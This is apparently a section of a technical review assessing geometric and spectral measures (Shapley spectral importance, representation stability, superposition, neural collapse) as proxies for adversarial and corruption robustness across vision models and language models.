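### Spectral importance scores

Photographs contain much more energy at low spatial frequencies (coarse structure) than at high ones (fine detail). White noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so it overwhelms the fine detail first. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2024) proposes that models that rely on coarse structure should therefore be more robust.

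They divide each image's spectrum into eight frequency bands and give the classifier a version of the image for each of the 256 possible combinations of bands. For each combination, they measure the gain in the log-probability of the correct class over an image with no bands. A band's importance is its Shapley value, the average improvement from adding it across every order in which the bands could be added.

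Suppose there are only two bands, and the gain is 3 with the low band alone, 1 with the high band alone and 5 with both. The low band adds 3 when it comes first and 4 when it comes second, so its importance is the average, 3.5. The high band adds 1 when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, so its importance is 1.5. The two values sum to the total gain of 5.

The spectral robustness score combines the normalised importances using weights that start at 1 for the lowest frequency band and fall by a quarter with each higher band, reaching about 0.13 for the highest. It measures only how outputs depend on the input, without using internal representations, so reparameterizations that leave the model's function unchanged cannot change the score.

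Luo and colleagues applied the score to ImageNet models from at least ten convolutional families and to three transformers (ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-T). The transformers clustered apart from most convolutional networks and scored higher, though EfficientNet, a convolutional design, had comparable scores. Across the models, higher scores were associated with lower error on standard image corruptions.

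The attack results are less convincing because they do not use robust accuracy. Luo and colleagues measured how much FGSM and PGD changed the probability of the correct class:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,Q(y\mid x)-Q(y\mid x^*)\,\big|,$$

where $Q$ is the model's probability, $x$ the original image and $x^*$ the attacked one. If an attack succeeds completely, $Q(y\mid x^*)$ is close to zero and the measure reduces to the model's original confidence. A model that gave the correct class 90% would then seem less robust than one that gave it 60%, though both had failed. This is a serious concern here because the attacks used budgets of 0.1 to 0.2. On pixel values from 0 to 1, that is about 6 to 13 times the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255.

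Luo and colleagues also chose the rate at which the weights fall because it gave the best correlation with robustness, so the reported correlations partly result from fitting. They report no correlations within model families. The transformers score higher, which matches their frequent advantage on natural corruptions but not the lack of a consistent gap between the families under AutoAttack. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can also fool networks by changing only low frequencies.

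### Geometric stability and corruption

A survey by Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, covers 170 pretrained vision models from 36 families. Its measure, named Shesha, asks whether different parts of a representation arrange the inputs in the same way. It splits the coordinates at random into halves $A$ and $B$, computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs from each half, and correlates the ranks of the two sets of distances:

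$$S=\mathbb{E}_{(A,B)}\big[\rho_s(D^{(A)},D^{(B)})\big].$$

Here $D^{(A)}$ and $D^{(B)}$ are the two sets of distances, $\rho_s$ is Spearman's rank correlation, and the average is over 30 random splits. A value near 1 means the two halves of the coordinates give nearly the same arrangement.

To test whether this predicts robustness to corruption, Raju applied 19 corruptions at their highest severity to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured the resulting drop in LogME, an estimate of how well a model's features suit a linear classifier for the task. A useful predictor would correlate negatively with this drop, since stable models should lose less. The correlation was −0.03 on CIFAR-100 and +0.26 on CIFAR-10 after controlling for each model's LogME on clean images. Raju concludes there is no consistent association with corruption robustness. The main results include no test of attacks.

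Geometric stability does not reliably predict performance on clean images either. Its correlation with LogME, averaged by family and excluding DINOv2, was 0.21 and not statistically significant. On three of the six datasets, DINOv2 had one of the two highest LogME values and one of the two lowest stabilities, but on satellite images it was among the most stable families. A model's stability relative to other models can therefore depend on the images used to measure it.

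The measure also depends on the choice of coordinates. In one demonstration, rotating a representation to align its coordinates with its principal directions lowered stability from 0.903 to nearly 0, although CKA between the two versions stayed at 1. This dependence is deliberate, because Raju intends the measure for analyses that use only some of a model's coordinates, but it is a drawback for comparing architectures, which differ in the rotations they permit.

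The corruption correlations pool all 36 families, but Raju declines to interpret a pooled correlation in another analysis, which covers 2,463 combinations of encoders and transformations. In that analysis, stability and CKA had a correlation of +0.75 under transformations such as random projection and added noise, and −0.47 when the representations were rewritten in terms of their leading principal directions. The pooled value therefore depends on how many cases of each kind the sample contains. A correlation over 170 models may likewise depend on how many come from each family.

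### Embedding shifts on a common scale

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far an image's representation moves when the image is perturbed. It tests six general-purpose encoders under nine non-adversarial changes, such as JPEG compression, blur and noise. Four of the encoders belong to the CLIP family (two vision transformers and two ResNets), and two are DINOv2 vision transformers. The scores are meant to be comparable across architectures and model sizes.

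An encoder outputs a vector, called an embedding, for each image, and every embedding is first scaled to length 1. The DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of the original image and its perturbed versions. It is 0 if the perturbations don't change the embedding, and it cannot exceed 1 because a ball of radius 1 contains every scaled embedding.

Liu and colleagues prefer the DivergenceRadius to a score based on the largest angle between two embeddings. For example, three embeddings that point 120 degrees apart in a plane are spread as evenly as possible, so the researchers want them to get the worst score, 1. Their DivergenceRadius is 1, but their angle-based score is $(1-\cos 120^\circ)/2=0.75$.

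Among CLIP models, each vision transformer had a lower DivergenceRadius than the ResNet of similar size for every perturbation and dataset. This compares architectures trained with the same objective, which many surveys don't do, but it includes only two pairs of models. The order of two models can also depend on the perturbation. Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.038 for a DINOv2 transformer and 0.084 for a CLIP transformer of the same size. Under defocus blur, it was 0.146 for the DINOv2 transformer and 0.108 for the CLIP transformer.

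For a CLIP ViT-L/14 and a DINOv2 ViT-g/14, accuracy on perturbed images fell roughly linearly as the radius rose. But Liu and colleagues fitted a separate line for each model, to see which images that model would misclassify. They did not test whether models with a smaller average radius lose less accuracy, which a comparison between ResNets and transformers would require. They left adversarial perturbations to future work.

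Scaling embeddings to length 1 removes differences in overall size, so doubling all of a model's features cannot change its score, but models can still differ in how far apart unrelated images are. If unrelated images are typically half as far apart in one model as in another, the same shift is twice as large relative to that distance, yet both models get the same DivergenceRadius. Dividing by the typical distance between images would correct for this, much as Ismalej and colleagues normalised displacement in their small networks.

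## Experiments that change robustness or geometry

When the robust models in a survey share a geometric property, the property may cause the robustness, the robustness may cause the property, or a training recipe may cause both. Experiments can help separate these possibilities by changing either the property or the robustness and measuring the other. This matters for transfer because a property that correlates with robustness only through a common recipe may not correlate with it in an architecture trained differently.

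It is hard to design a useful experiment that changes only a network's robustness or only its geometry. Training a network differently to make it more robust also changes its accuracy and its features. Rescaling a network's features changes their geometry without affecting robustness, so a useful experiment on geometry has to change what the network computes.

### Robust networks of different architectures

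Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, asked whether different architectures become more alike as adversarial training makes them more robust. They first had to deal with a flaw in CKA and similar scores, which can rate two networks as similar even when they rely on different features. In a blog post, *a better index of similarity*, Jones gives the example of two imaginary networks, one that detects cat ears and one that detects cat tails. Photographs that show ears usually show tails too, so the networks respond to the same photographs and CKA rates them as similar.

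Their remedy was to build images that contain only the features a given network uses. They start with a seed image $s$, such as a toucan, and a target image $t$, such as a cat. Gradient descent then changes the toucan's pixels to minimise

$$\|h(s)-h(t)\|,$$

where $h$ is the network's penultimate representation. For the tail detector, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail, to which the ear detector does not respond. Across pairs of nine ImageNet architectures, CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary photographs and was much lower on these inverted images.

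Jones and colleagues found that more robust networks resembled networks of other architectures more closely, even when those other networks were not robust. They concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations.

Two other papers support the trend. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed the same measure and found high similarity among adversarially trained networks of different designs on CIFAR-10. Ordinary CKA did not reveal the change because it was high for similarly trained networks whether or not they were robust. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) compares how small changes to an image alter its representation in each network. By this measure too, architectures became more alike as the budget used in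 adversarial training increased.

Nanda and colleagues found that two methods of robust training made the same architecture, VGG16, robust in different ways. The convergence between architectures may therefore come partly from a shared training method, and not only from robustness itself.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the test with four similarity measures on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they used up to seven convolutional networks, trained against perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 3 on ImageNet and up to 1 on CIFAR-10.

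On full ImageNet, all four similarity measures rose with robustness. On the other two datasets, only the overlap between nearest-neighbour lists correlated significantly with robustness for ordinary images. For inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. More robust networks thus used more similar features, but their overall arrangements of ordinary images were not always more similar.

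As the networks became more robust, their predictions did not converge, and pairs of them agreed on a smaller share of ordinary images. Lower accuracy explains some of this. The ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.8% without adversarial training to 62.8% at the largest budget. Two networks that are each right 75.8% of the time must agree on at least 51.6% of images, but at 62.8% the minimum is 25.7%. Klabunde and colleagues report that agreement rose relative to the range that accuracy allows, but it stayed well below the maximum, which nearly identical networks should approach.

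The researchers traced the disagreement to the final layer. For the most robust ImageNet networks, representations were more similar by three of the four measures on images where two networks disagreed than on those where they agreed. When the researchers replaced each final layer with a newly trained one, agreement rose above that of both the original robust networks and the original ordinary ones, but the networks lost some accuracy and robustness.

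Any proxy computed only from representations can miss differences in robustness, because the final layer determines where the decision boundary lies. Suppose two networks both represent an image as $(1, 0.2)$. If one classifies by the sign of the first coordinate and the other by the sign of the second, the image lies 1 unit from the first network's boundary but only 0.2 units from the second's. The second network's answer is then much easier to change, provided both networks amplify pixel changes equally.

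The similarity results also don't support proxies based on raw distances, because all four measures are unaffected by overall scale. The experiments do support comparing scale-free scores among robust convolutional networks trained on the same data with the same method. It still helps to check that the training worked, because the DenseNet-161 trained with a budget of 1 on ImageNet kept only 13% accuracy under attack, while the other six networks kept 56% to 67%.

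Klabunde and colleagues tested no transformers. The *Frames* paper compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, but did not test whether robustness makes them converge. Ordinary CKA showed more uniform layers in the transformer than in the ResNet, as Raghu and colleagues had found. When the comparison used small changes around each image, the transformer's layers differed more from one another. Attacks are also small changes around an image, so ordinary CKA may be a poor measure of the similarity that matters for robustness.

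### Opposite rankings in 48 small networks

In a November 2026 experiment on 48 small networks, Ismalej and colleagues found that the same defences could rank in opposite orders when measured by accuracy under attack and by the movement of representations. Each network had hidden layers of 128 and 64 units and was trained on 1,000 images. The 45 defended networks covered three kinds of attack, five budgets and three random seeds.

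Besides FGSM, the researchers used the milder attack described earlier, which they call $\ell_\infty$, and an $\ell_2$ attack, which scales the gradient to a fixed Euclidean length. At the second-largest budget, the results were:

| Attack used in training | Average Euclidean size of that attack | Accuracy lost under that attack | Accuracy lost under FGSM | Movement of representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
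| FGSM | 1.33 | 18.6 points | 18.6 points | least |
| $\ell_2$ | 0.76 | 22.0 points | 23.1 points | middle |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 0.32 | 8.9 points | 37.8 points | most |

The $\ell_\infty$-trained networks look the most robust under their own attack, which changes the image only a quarter as much as FGSM does. But their representations moved furthest, averaged over all three attacks, and they lost the most accuracy under every attack at each of the four larger budgets. $\ell_\infty$ training is therefore the worst defence by both accuracy and geometry when all the networks are tested on the same attacks.

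The defended and undefended networks also differed in geometry. At every budget, each attack moved the defended networks' representations no further than the undefended networks' representations, relative to the typical distance between clean images.

That normalisation was necessary because a proxy that scored larger distances as more robust would have ranked the undefended networks above the FGSM-trained ones. In the penultimate layer, the median distance between two clean images was 31.0 in the undefended networks but 23.1 in the networks trained with FGSM at the second-largest budget.

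Ismalej and colleagues took most of their published measurements after compressing the penultimate layer's 64 dimensions to three with M-PHATE, a visualisation method, and this compression changed the results. Under an FGSM attack on the undefended networks with a budget of 4/255, every attacked image still had its clean version among its ten nearest clean neighbours in the original features. After compression, only 78% did.

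The paper calls its geometric measurements "a natural architecture- and attack-agnostic benchmark". But the experiment tested only one fully connected architecture, on MNIST, a very easy dataset, so it gives no evidence that a given amount of movement means the same thing in a ResNet and a vision transformer.

### How overlapping features help an attacker

Superposition is the packing of more features into a representation than it has dimensions, so that features overlap. A feature in this sense is a property of the input, such as having wheels, that a layer represents as a direction. If features with directions $v_i$ are present with strengths $a_i$, the representation is $h=\sum_i a_iv_i$. With directions of length 1, projecting $h$ onto the direction of feature $j$ gives

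$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It would vanish if all feature directions were perpendicular, but a layer with $d$ dimensions can have only $d$ perpendicular directions. Interference usually does little harm because few features are present in any one input, but an attacker can produce it on purpose. For example, adding 50 features at a strength of 0.02, each with an overlap of 0.1 with the target, shifts the reading of the target by $50\times0.02\times0.1=0.1$.

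A two-dimensional example shows how this changes an answer. Suppose a network receives the evidence for each of four classes, A, B, C and D, and should choose the class with the most evidence. It compresses the four numbers into two dimensions by giving the classes the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and scores each class by projecting the compressed input onto that class's direction. A's score is then the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and B's score is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D.

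| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Score before the attack | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Score after the attack | 0.42 | 0.44 | −0.42 | −0.44 |

No number in the input changes by more than 0.04, and A still has the most evidence, but the network's answer changes to B. A small amount of evidence for C lowered A's score, even though C is far from winning. With four dimensions, each class could have its own perpendicular direction, and the scores would equal the evidence. An attacker would then have to change the numbers by 0.05, which would make the evidence for A and B equal.

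Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on larger versions of this task, with up to 90 classes in 30 dimensions. They prove that, for a given Euclidean size, the perturbation that most raises class $k$ relative to class $j$ is

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_k-w_j),$$

where $W_e$ maps the input to the representation, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the final layer's weights for the two classes. In the four-class example, this means lowering A and D and raising B and C (D is already at zero and cannot fall). PGD found almost exactly these perturbations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the formula.

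Narrowing a layer increases overlap but also reduces the network's capacity, which might itself make the network fragile. Stevinson and colleagues ran several controls. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks produced an error without also changing the correct answer. When they fixed the number of dimensions and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily, although adding classes also makes the task harder.

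The cleanest control changed the overlap of one class inside a network by keeping its direction perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not affect that class's inputs, but they still disturbed the inputs of classes that overlapped. Width and task were the same for every class, so the difference must come from the overlap.

The team then tested vision transformers on four image datasets by inserting a narrow layer before the final one. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the pixel changes pushed towards each class and compared this with the push predicted from the overlap between class directions. They left out the original class and the class the attack reached, since these would match automatically. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100,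 it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

These correlations describe which classes an attack disturbs, not how often it succeeds. The narrow layers also lowered the transformers' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 59% with two dimensions and 89% with ten. This drop is unlikely to explain the trend in overlap, because the trend also appeared in ResNet-50s that kept more of their accuracy.

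Overlap can arise without a deliberately narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased the penalty on large weights in a transformer with 384-dimensional representations, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and overlap rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ten classes need nine dimensions to spread out evenly, as they do in neural collapse, so with six dimensions some pairs of classes must be closer together than in that arrangement. RDI could miss such pairs because it averages over classes.

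Overlap is a plausible basis for a metric that covers several architectures, since every classifier or language model with a linear final layer has class or token directions to compare. Counting features per dimension is not enough, though. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a ResNet-18 maps 512 dimensions to 1,000 ImageNet classes, while Llama 3 8B maps 4,096 dimensions to more than 128,000 tokens. The ResNet therefore has about 2 outputs per dimension and Llama about 31. But two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine of typical size $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.044 for the ResNet and 0.016 for Llama, so a typical pair of directions could overlap less in Llama.

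The experiments show that overlap is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but, as Stevinson and colleagues stress, not that it is necessary. An attacker uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and in a large model that may be a weakness other than overlap.

### How adversarial training changes the number of features

If overlap makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training might be expected to reduce it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested both directions of cause in small models. Each model compresses 100 input features into 20 dimensions and tries to reconstruct them:

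$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b).$$

One experiment varied the amount of superposition by changing how often features are present. When features are rare, two of them seldom occur together, so more of them can overlap in the model. Across 30 models, vulnerability generally rose with the number of features per dimension, but it dipped when features formed opposite pairs, as A and C do in the four-class example. Changing how often features appear also changes the test inputs, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition.

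In the other direction, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension for the same kind of input. Models trained without it had about twice as much interference between features. However, adversarially trained models were often more robust than other models with the same number of features per dimension. So even in this simple setting, the number of features per dimension does not fully determine robustness, and the arrangement of the features must matter too.

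Gorton and Lewis could change the robustness of a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, but had no way to change its superposition. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The more robust the ResNet, the more accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its activations, which they interpret as less overlap between features. They could think of no other explanation, but a robust network may instead discard fine detail from the image, leaving simpler activations that are easier to rebuild however much the remaining features overlap.

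Their autoencoders also showed how attacks change the number of active features in the ResNet's last stage. A clean image activated 126 features on average, and an image attacked with PGD activated 351. FGSM, a weaker attack, raised the number only to 128.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a model drop features that an attacker can easily erase, so the remaining features need less overlap. To test this, Elimadi built a 100-feature model with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. After adversarial training, the model had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings of feature frequency. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those settings.

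The experiment's design made such a close match hard to avoid. The attack could change an input by 10% of its average length. When a fifth of the features are present, that is about 1.3, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker could therefore wipe out several weak features at once, so keeping them would have helped the model little. Elimadi also chose the four settings from the range in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than ordinary training did. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much it contributes to the effect in an image classifier.

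Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. They also train a sparse autoencoder, but then calculate each feature's share $p_i$ of the total activation and define the effective number of features as

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

Four features with equal shares of the activation give $F=4$. If one feature has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is only 1.18. The paper's measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons.

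Adversarial training changed the number of features in fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with between two and ten classes. With two classes, it raised the number of features, in some cases doubling it, while with ten classes it lowered the number by up to 60%. The effect also depended on network capacity. In single-layer networks on MNIST, adversarial training reduced the number of features when there were 8 to 32 hidden units and increased it when there were 128 to 512. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number fell in the early layers and rose sharply in the later ones.

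Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence, while one short of capacity has to give some up. This fits the other results reasonably well. The models of Gorton and Lewis and of Elimadi represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, so capacity is scarce, and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is demanding for a ResNet-18. But the methods also differ, since one paper judges a ResNet by how well an autoencoder reconstructs its activations and the other by how evenly activation is spread over features.

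Bereska and colleagues' result shows that robust training doesn't always leave fewer features. That is not enough to contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability, though they say it does. A network with 512 neurons can go from 100 effective features to 200 and still have room to give each its own direction. Even if the extra features do overlap, the network may have become more robust for another reason that outweighs the added interference.

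If a higher feature count goes with more robustness in a wide network on an easy task but less in a narrow network on a hard one, a count from a single model cannot be interpreted without knowing which case applies. This reversal occurs within both fully connected and convolutional networks, so the problem arises even without comparing the two. Bereska and colleagues did not test adversarial training on transformers.

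### Changing attention and position in vision transformers

In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (August 2026), Ponnock tested whether the structure of a vision transformer's attention maps affects its robustness. These maps record how much each patch of an image draws on every other patch, and people often treat a tidy map as a sign of a good model. The experiment used small vision transformers (ViT-S/16) and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Some models started with a pretrained teacher's weights, while others started with random weights and learned to copy the teacher's attention maps as they developed their own features.

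The copies reproduced the teacher's attention almost perfectly. By a standard measure of divergence, their attention was on average 97 times closer to the teacher's than that of the models that had started from the teacher's weights. Ponnock measured robustness as accuracy on shifted images divided by accuracy on ordinary ones. The shifted images included difficult photographs, sketches and artistic renditions, but none were adversarial.

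Earlier research found that models which copy attention are less robust than models that inherit weights. Ponnock found the same gap but traced much of it to stopping training too soon. Across 15 runs that copied attention, robustness rose almost linearly with the epoch at which training stopped ($r=0.978$), even though the attention structure hardly differed between copies that stopped at epoch 145 and at epoch 290. When three of the copies completed their training, the gap fell below 0.01 for two of them.

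To test whether changing attention would change robustness, Ponnock also added a penalty that discouraged different patches from attending to the same places, and tried it at four strengths. The attention maps became steadily less redundant, by up to half the difference between the copies and the models with inherited weights. At equal accuracy on ordinary images, robustness did not detectably change. Comparisons between individual models were noisy by half to one percentage point, so the test could have missed a small effect.

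This is fairly good evidence that redundancy in attention does not drive robustness to natural shifts, at least over the range tested. The link with training time is less certain. It was measured using the ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy, and Ponnock reports that it turns negative when effective robustness is measured from a fitted line instead. The test of the penalty avoids this problem by comparing models with equal accuracy.

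The result covers one size of vision transformer and could differ under adversarial attacks. A metric based on attention maps could not be used across all these architectures in any case, because a ResNet has no attention maps. The result does not extend to distances between representations, because the copies shared the teacher's attention but not its features.

Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, changed a different component, the position codes that tell a vision transformer where each patch came from. Mannes trained models of about 22 million parameters with three kinds of position code or with none, and measured whether nearby patches have similar representations. The score is the rank correlation

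$$\rho\big(S_{ij},\,-D_{ij}\big)$$

over all pairs of patches, where $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two patches' vectors and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between their places in the image.

The raw score was a poor measure of what a model had learned. Untrained models without position codes scored 0.57 to 0.64, because neighbouring patches of a photograph tend to look alike. Mannes therefore shuffled the patches while leaving the position codes in place. The score fell to nearly zero in models trained without codes, but much of the spatial structure survived in models with any of the three kinds of code. That structure must therefore have come from the codes rather than the patches' content.

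The models with this anchored structure also lost less accuracy on damaged images. Mannes measured fragility as the share of accuracy lost, so a model that drops from 70% to 49% has a fragility of 0.3. Models with position codes were much less fragile than those without under severe JPEG compression, and they were also less fragile under blur, though by a smaller margin. Spatial structure developed differently from layer to layer depending on which of the three kinds of code a model used, but fragility was broadly similar across the three, so much of the variation in geometry had little bearing on robustness.

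As a control, some models had position codes but received the patches in a new random order at every training step, so no code ever corresponded to a fixed place. These models lost their spatial structure after shuffling and were fragile too. Having the codes is evidently not enough if a model can't learn which place each one represents.

The experiment shows that access to reliable position information affects both geometry and robustness to these kinds of damage, but it cannot show that geometry causes the robustness. A model without position codes has to infer a patch's position from its content, which severe compression destroys, so the model would be fragile whatever its similarity score. Mannes likewise calls the evidence "intervention-based rather than strictly causal".

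There is also little reason to expect the same relation in other architectures. Convolutional networks have no position codes to remove, and they can pick up position from the zeros that pad the edges of an image. As Mannes notes, decoder-only language models can recover word order even when trained without position codes. Removing the codes would therefore be a weaker intervention in these models than in a vision transformer. Blur and JPEG compression also have no obvious counterpart in text.

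## Tests on language models

No published study appears to have computed RDI, or any other class-separation metric developed on image classifiers, on decoder-only language models and compared the scores with attack results. However, several studies relate the geometry of a language model's representations, also called hidden states, to refusal and to attacks. They show which choices such a test would require and how much the score would depend on those choices.

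### What to count as a class

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, and an attack succeeds when the model picks the wrong one. *RDI* groups inputs by the class the model predicts. The most literal way to apply this to a language model is to treat every vocabulary token as a class and group prompts by the token the model ranks highest.

Most of those groups would be tiny or empty. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) looked for tokens that came next at least 50 times in the validation part of a Wikipedia dataset. Only 500 to 560 tokens qualified, although GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000. RDI divides by the number of inputs in each class, so an empty class leaves it undefined. It also weights all classes equally, so a token that appeared twice would count as much as "the".

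A perturbation that changes the next token does not necessarily cause an error either, since an answer that begins with "A" may be just as good as one that begins with "The". Separation between tokens therefore indicates, at best, how easily an attacker can change the next token, which is not what people mean by a chatbot's robustness.

Another option is to use two classes, harmful and harmless requests. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, measure their separation along the line through the two class averages. If $p$ is a prompt's position on that line, the score is

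$$\frac{(\text{mean of } p \text{ for harmful prompts}-\text{mean of } p \text{ for harmless prompts})^2}{\text{variance of } p \text{ for harmful}+\text{variance of } p \text{ for harmless}}.$$

Like RDI, this ratio does not change when all representations double in size. Unlike RDI, it ignores spread in every direction except the line between the two class averages. Suppose a model has 4,096-dimensional representations, the two averages lie 4 units apart, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The ratio is $16/2=8$, and a classifier with its threshold halfway between the averages gets 97.7% of prompts right. For RDI, each average lies 2 units from the overall centre, while a typical prompt lies $\sqrt{4096}=64$ units from its class average. RDI is then $(2-64)/64\approx-0.97$, close to its minimum. Real representations vary in fewer directions, which reduces the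 disagreement, but a model can still score high on the ratio and low on RDI.

With two classes, the source of the labels also matters. RDI would group prompts by the model's own behaviour, comparing refused prompts with answered ones, while a researcher's labels would separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A successful jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, falls in the answered class under RDI's grouping and in the harmful class under the researcher's.

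The language task closest to image classification is labelling text, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. There are few classes, each text has a correct label, and the logits can be restricted to the tokens that name the labels. RDI would be easy to compute, and researchers could test it by counting how often attacks change the model's label. However, the result would describe robustness only in review classification, and a model might do well at that and still be easy to jailbreak.

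### Neural collapse in next-token prediction

If language models moved towards neural collapse, in which token classes become tight and evenly spaced, separation scores would at least have the same upper limit in language models as in image classifiers. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which collapse normally appears, none of which language modelling meets: few classes relative to the width of the layer, classes of equal size, one correct label for near-identical inputs, and training continued past zero error. The proof by Súkeník and colleagues that collapse is optimal in deep transformers also assumes equal class sizes.

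Wu and Papyan trained small language models on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories with 29,233 distinct tokens. The average token had about 16,000 examples, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Over half of the sequences began "Once upon a time", and a comma followed in only three-quarters of those cases, so no model could predict the next token perfectly. The token classes also could not be evenly spaced, because a layer of width $d$ can hold at most $d+1$ evenly spaced classes and the widest models had 1,024 dimensions.

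Some properties of collapse nevertheless strengthened as the models grew and trained for longer. The token averages spread out more uniformly over a sphere, and the models more often chose the token whose average was nearest. Both properties also correlated with better prediction of unseen text among 21 models that differed only in the order of their training data ($R^2=0.49$ for each). Wu and Papyan did not attack the models, so these results are not evidence about robustness.

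Wu and Papyan's finding that classes became tighter is less certain. The usual measure divides the variance within two classes by the squared distance between their averages. Wu and Papyan divide by that squared distance a second time, to give more weight to pairs that are hard to tell apart. Doubling every representation therefore cuts their score to a quarter, although the usual measure would not change, and the token averages did grow longer in wider and longer-trained models. Abrahao found that this version had produced a false trend of two orders of magnitude across model sizes in an earlier draft of the same work. The trend disappeared with the usual measure.

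A popular test for even spacing is also unreliable. In a collapsed network with $K$ classes, the cosine between any two centred class averages is $-1/(K-1)$. Abrahao shows that the average cosine takes this value for any $K$ centred vectors of equal length. For example, the vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ have four pairs with cosine 0 and two with cosine −1. The average cosine is $-1/3$, as in a collapsed four-class network, although the vectors are not evenly spaced.

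Abrahao studied 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and split the variance of hidden states in the second-to-last layer into three parts. In every model except GPT-2 XL, differences between contexts that lead to the same next token made up 79% to 91% of the variance. Differences between ten broad categories of token made up 4% to 12%, and differences between tokens in the same category made up 4% to 13%. In GPT-2 XL, differences between categories made up 28%.

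These shares allow a rough estimate of RDI, with the ten categories as classes and root-mean-square distances in place of average ones. The estimate is between −0.79 and −0.63 for 13 of the models. Every image classifier that Song and colleagues tested had a positive RDI, so the language models would all rank below the image classifiers. GPT-2 XL has the highest estimate among the language models, −0.38, but Abrahao treats it as degenerate because its category centres lie almost on a line. The estimate also depends on the choice of classes, rising from −0.69 to −0.54 for Pythia-70M when each token is its own class.

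A low score here is not a sign of poor training. Take a category with two tokens, such as "he" and "she", and let $\bar q$ be the average probability of the first. Abrahao proves that the variance $D$ of the hidden states within the category satisfies

$$D\;\geq\;\frac{16\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\,I,$$

where $R$ is an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' output weights and $I$ is the information, in nats, that the hidden state carries about which token comes next. If the tokens are equally common and $I$ is 0.5, the variance must be at least $2/R^2$. Only if context did not help to choose between them could the hidden states collapse to a point.

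The proof covers pairs of tokens, and the version for larger categories is a conjecture. In 286 pairs from four models, the variance of the gap between the two logits always exceeded the minimum that the proof implies, typically by a factor of 21. A metric can reasonably penalise variation within a class in an image classifier, where it is mostly irrelevant to the label, but in a language model some of that variation helps determine the right next word.

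Separation does not rise steadily as a language model improves, either. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand training steps, fell to 5% to 7% by mid-training, and partly recovered in four of six model sizes. Prediction improved throughout, so a metric that rewards separation between categories would score an early checkpoint above a much better later one.

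### Layer, token position and comparison set

The separation between harmful and harmless prompts also depends on the layer at which it is measured. *TERM* (2026) measured how well attention entropy, which is high when a model spreads its attention widely, distinguishes harmful requests from school mathematics problems in ten language models. The separation was good over broad ranges of layers, but it fell sharply at the final layer of Qwen3-0.6B and dipped narrowly at other layers in the Gemma models. A metric that always uses the final layer, as most image-derived proxies do, would therefore give Qwen3-0.6B a lower score than it would get at a slightly earlier layer.

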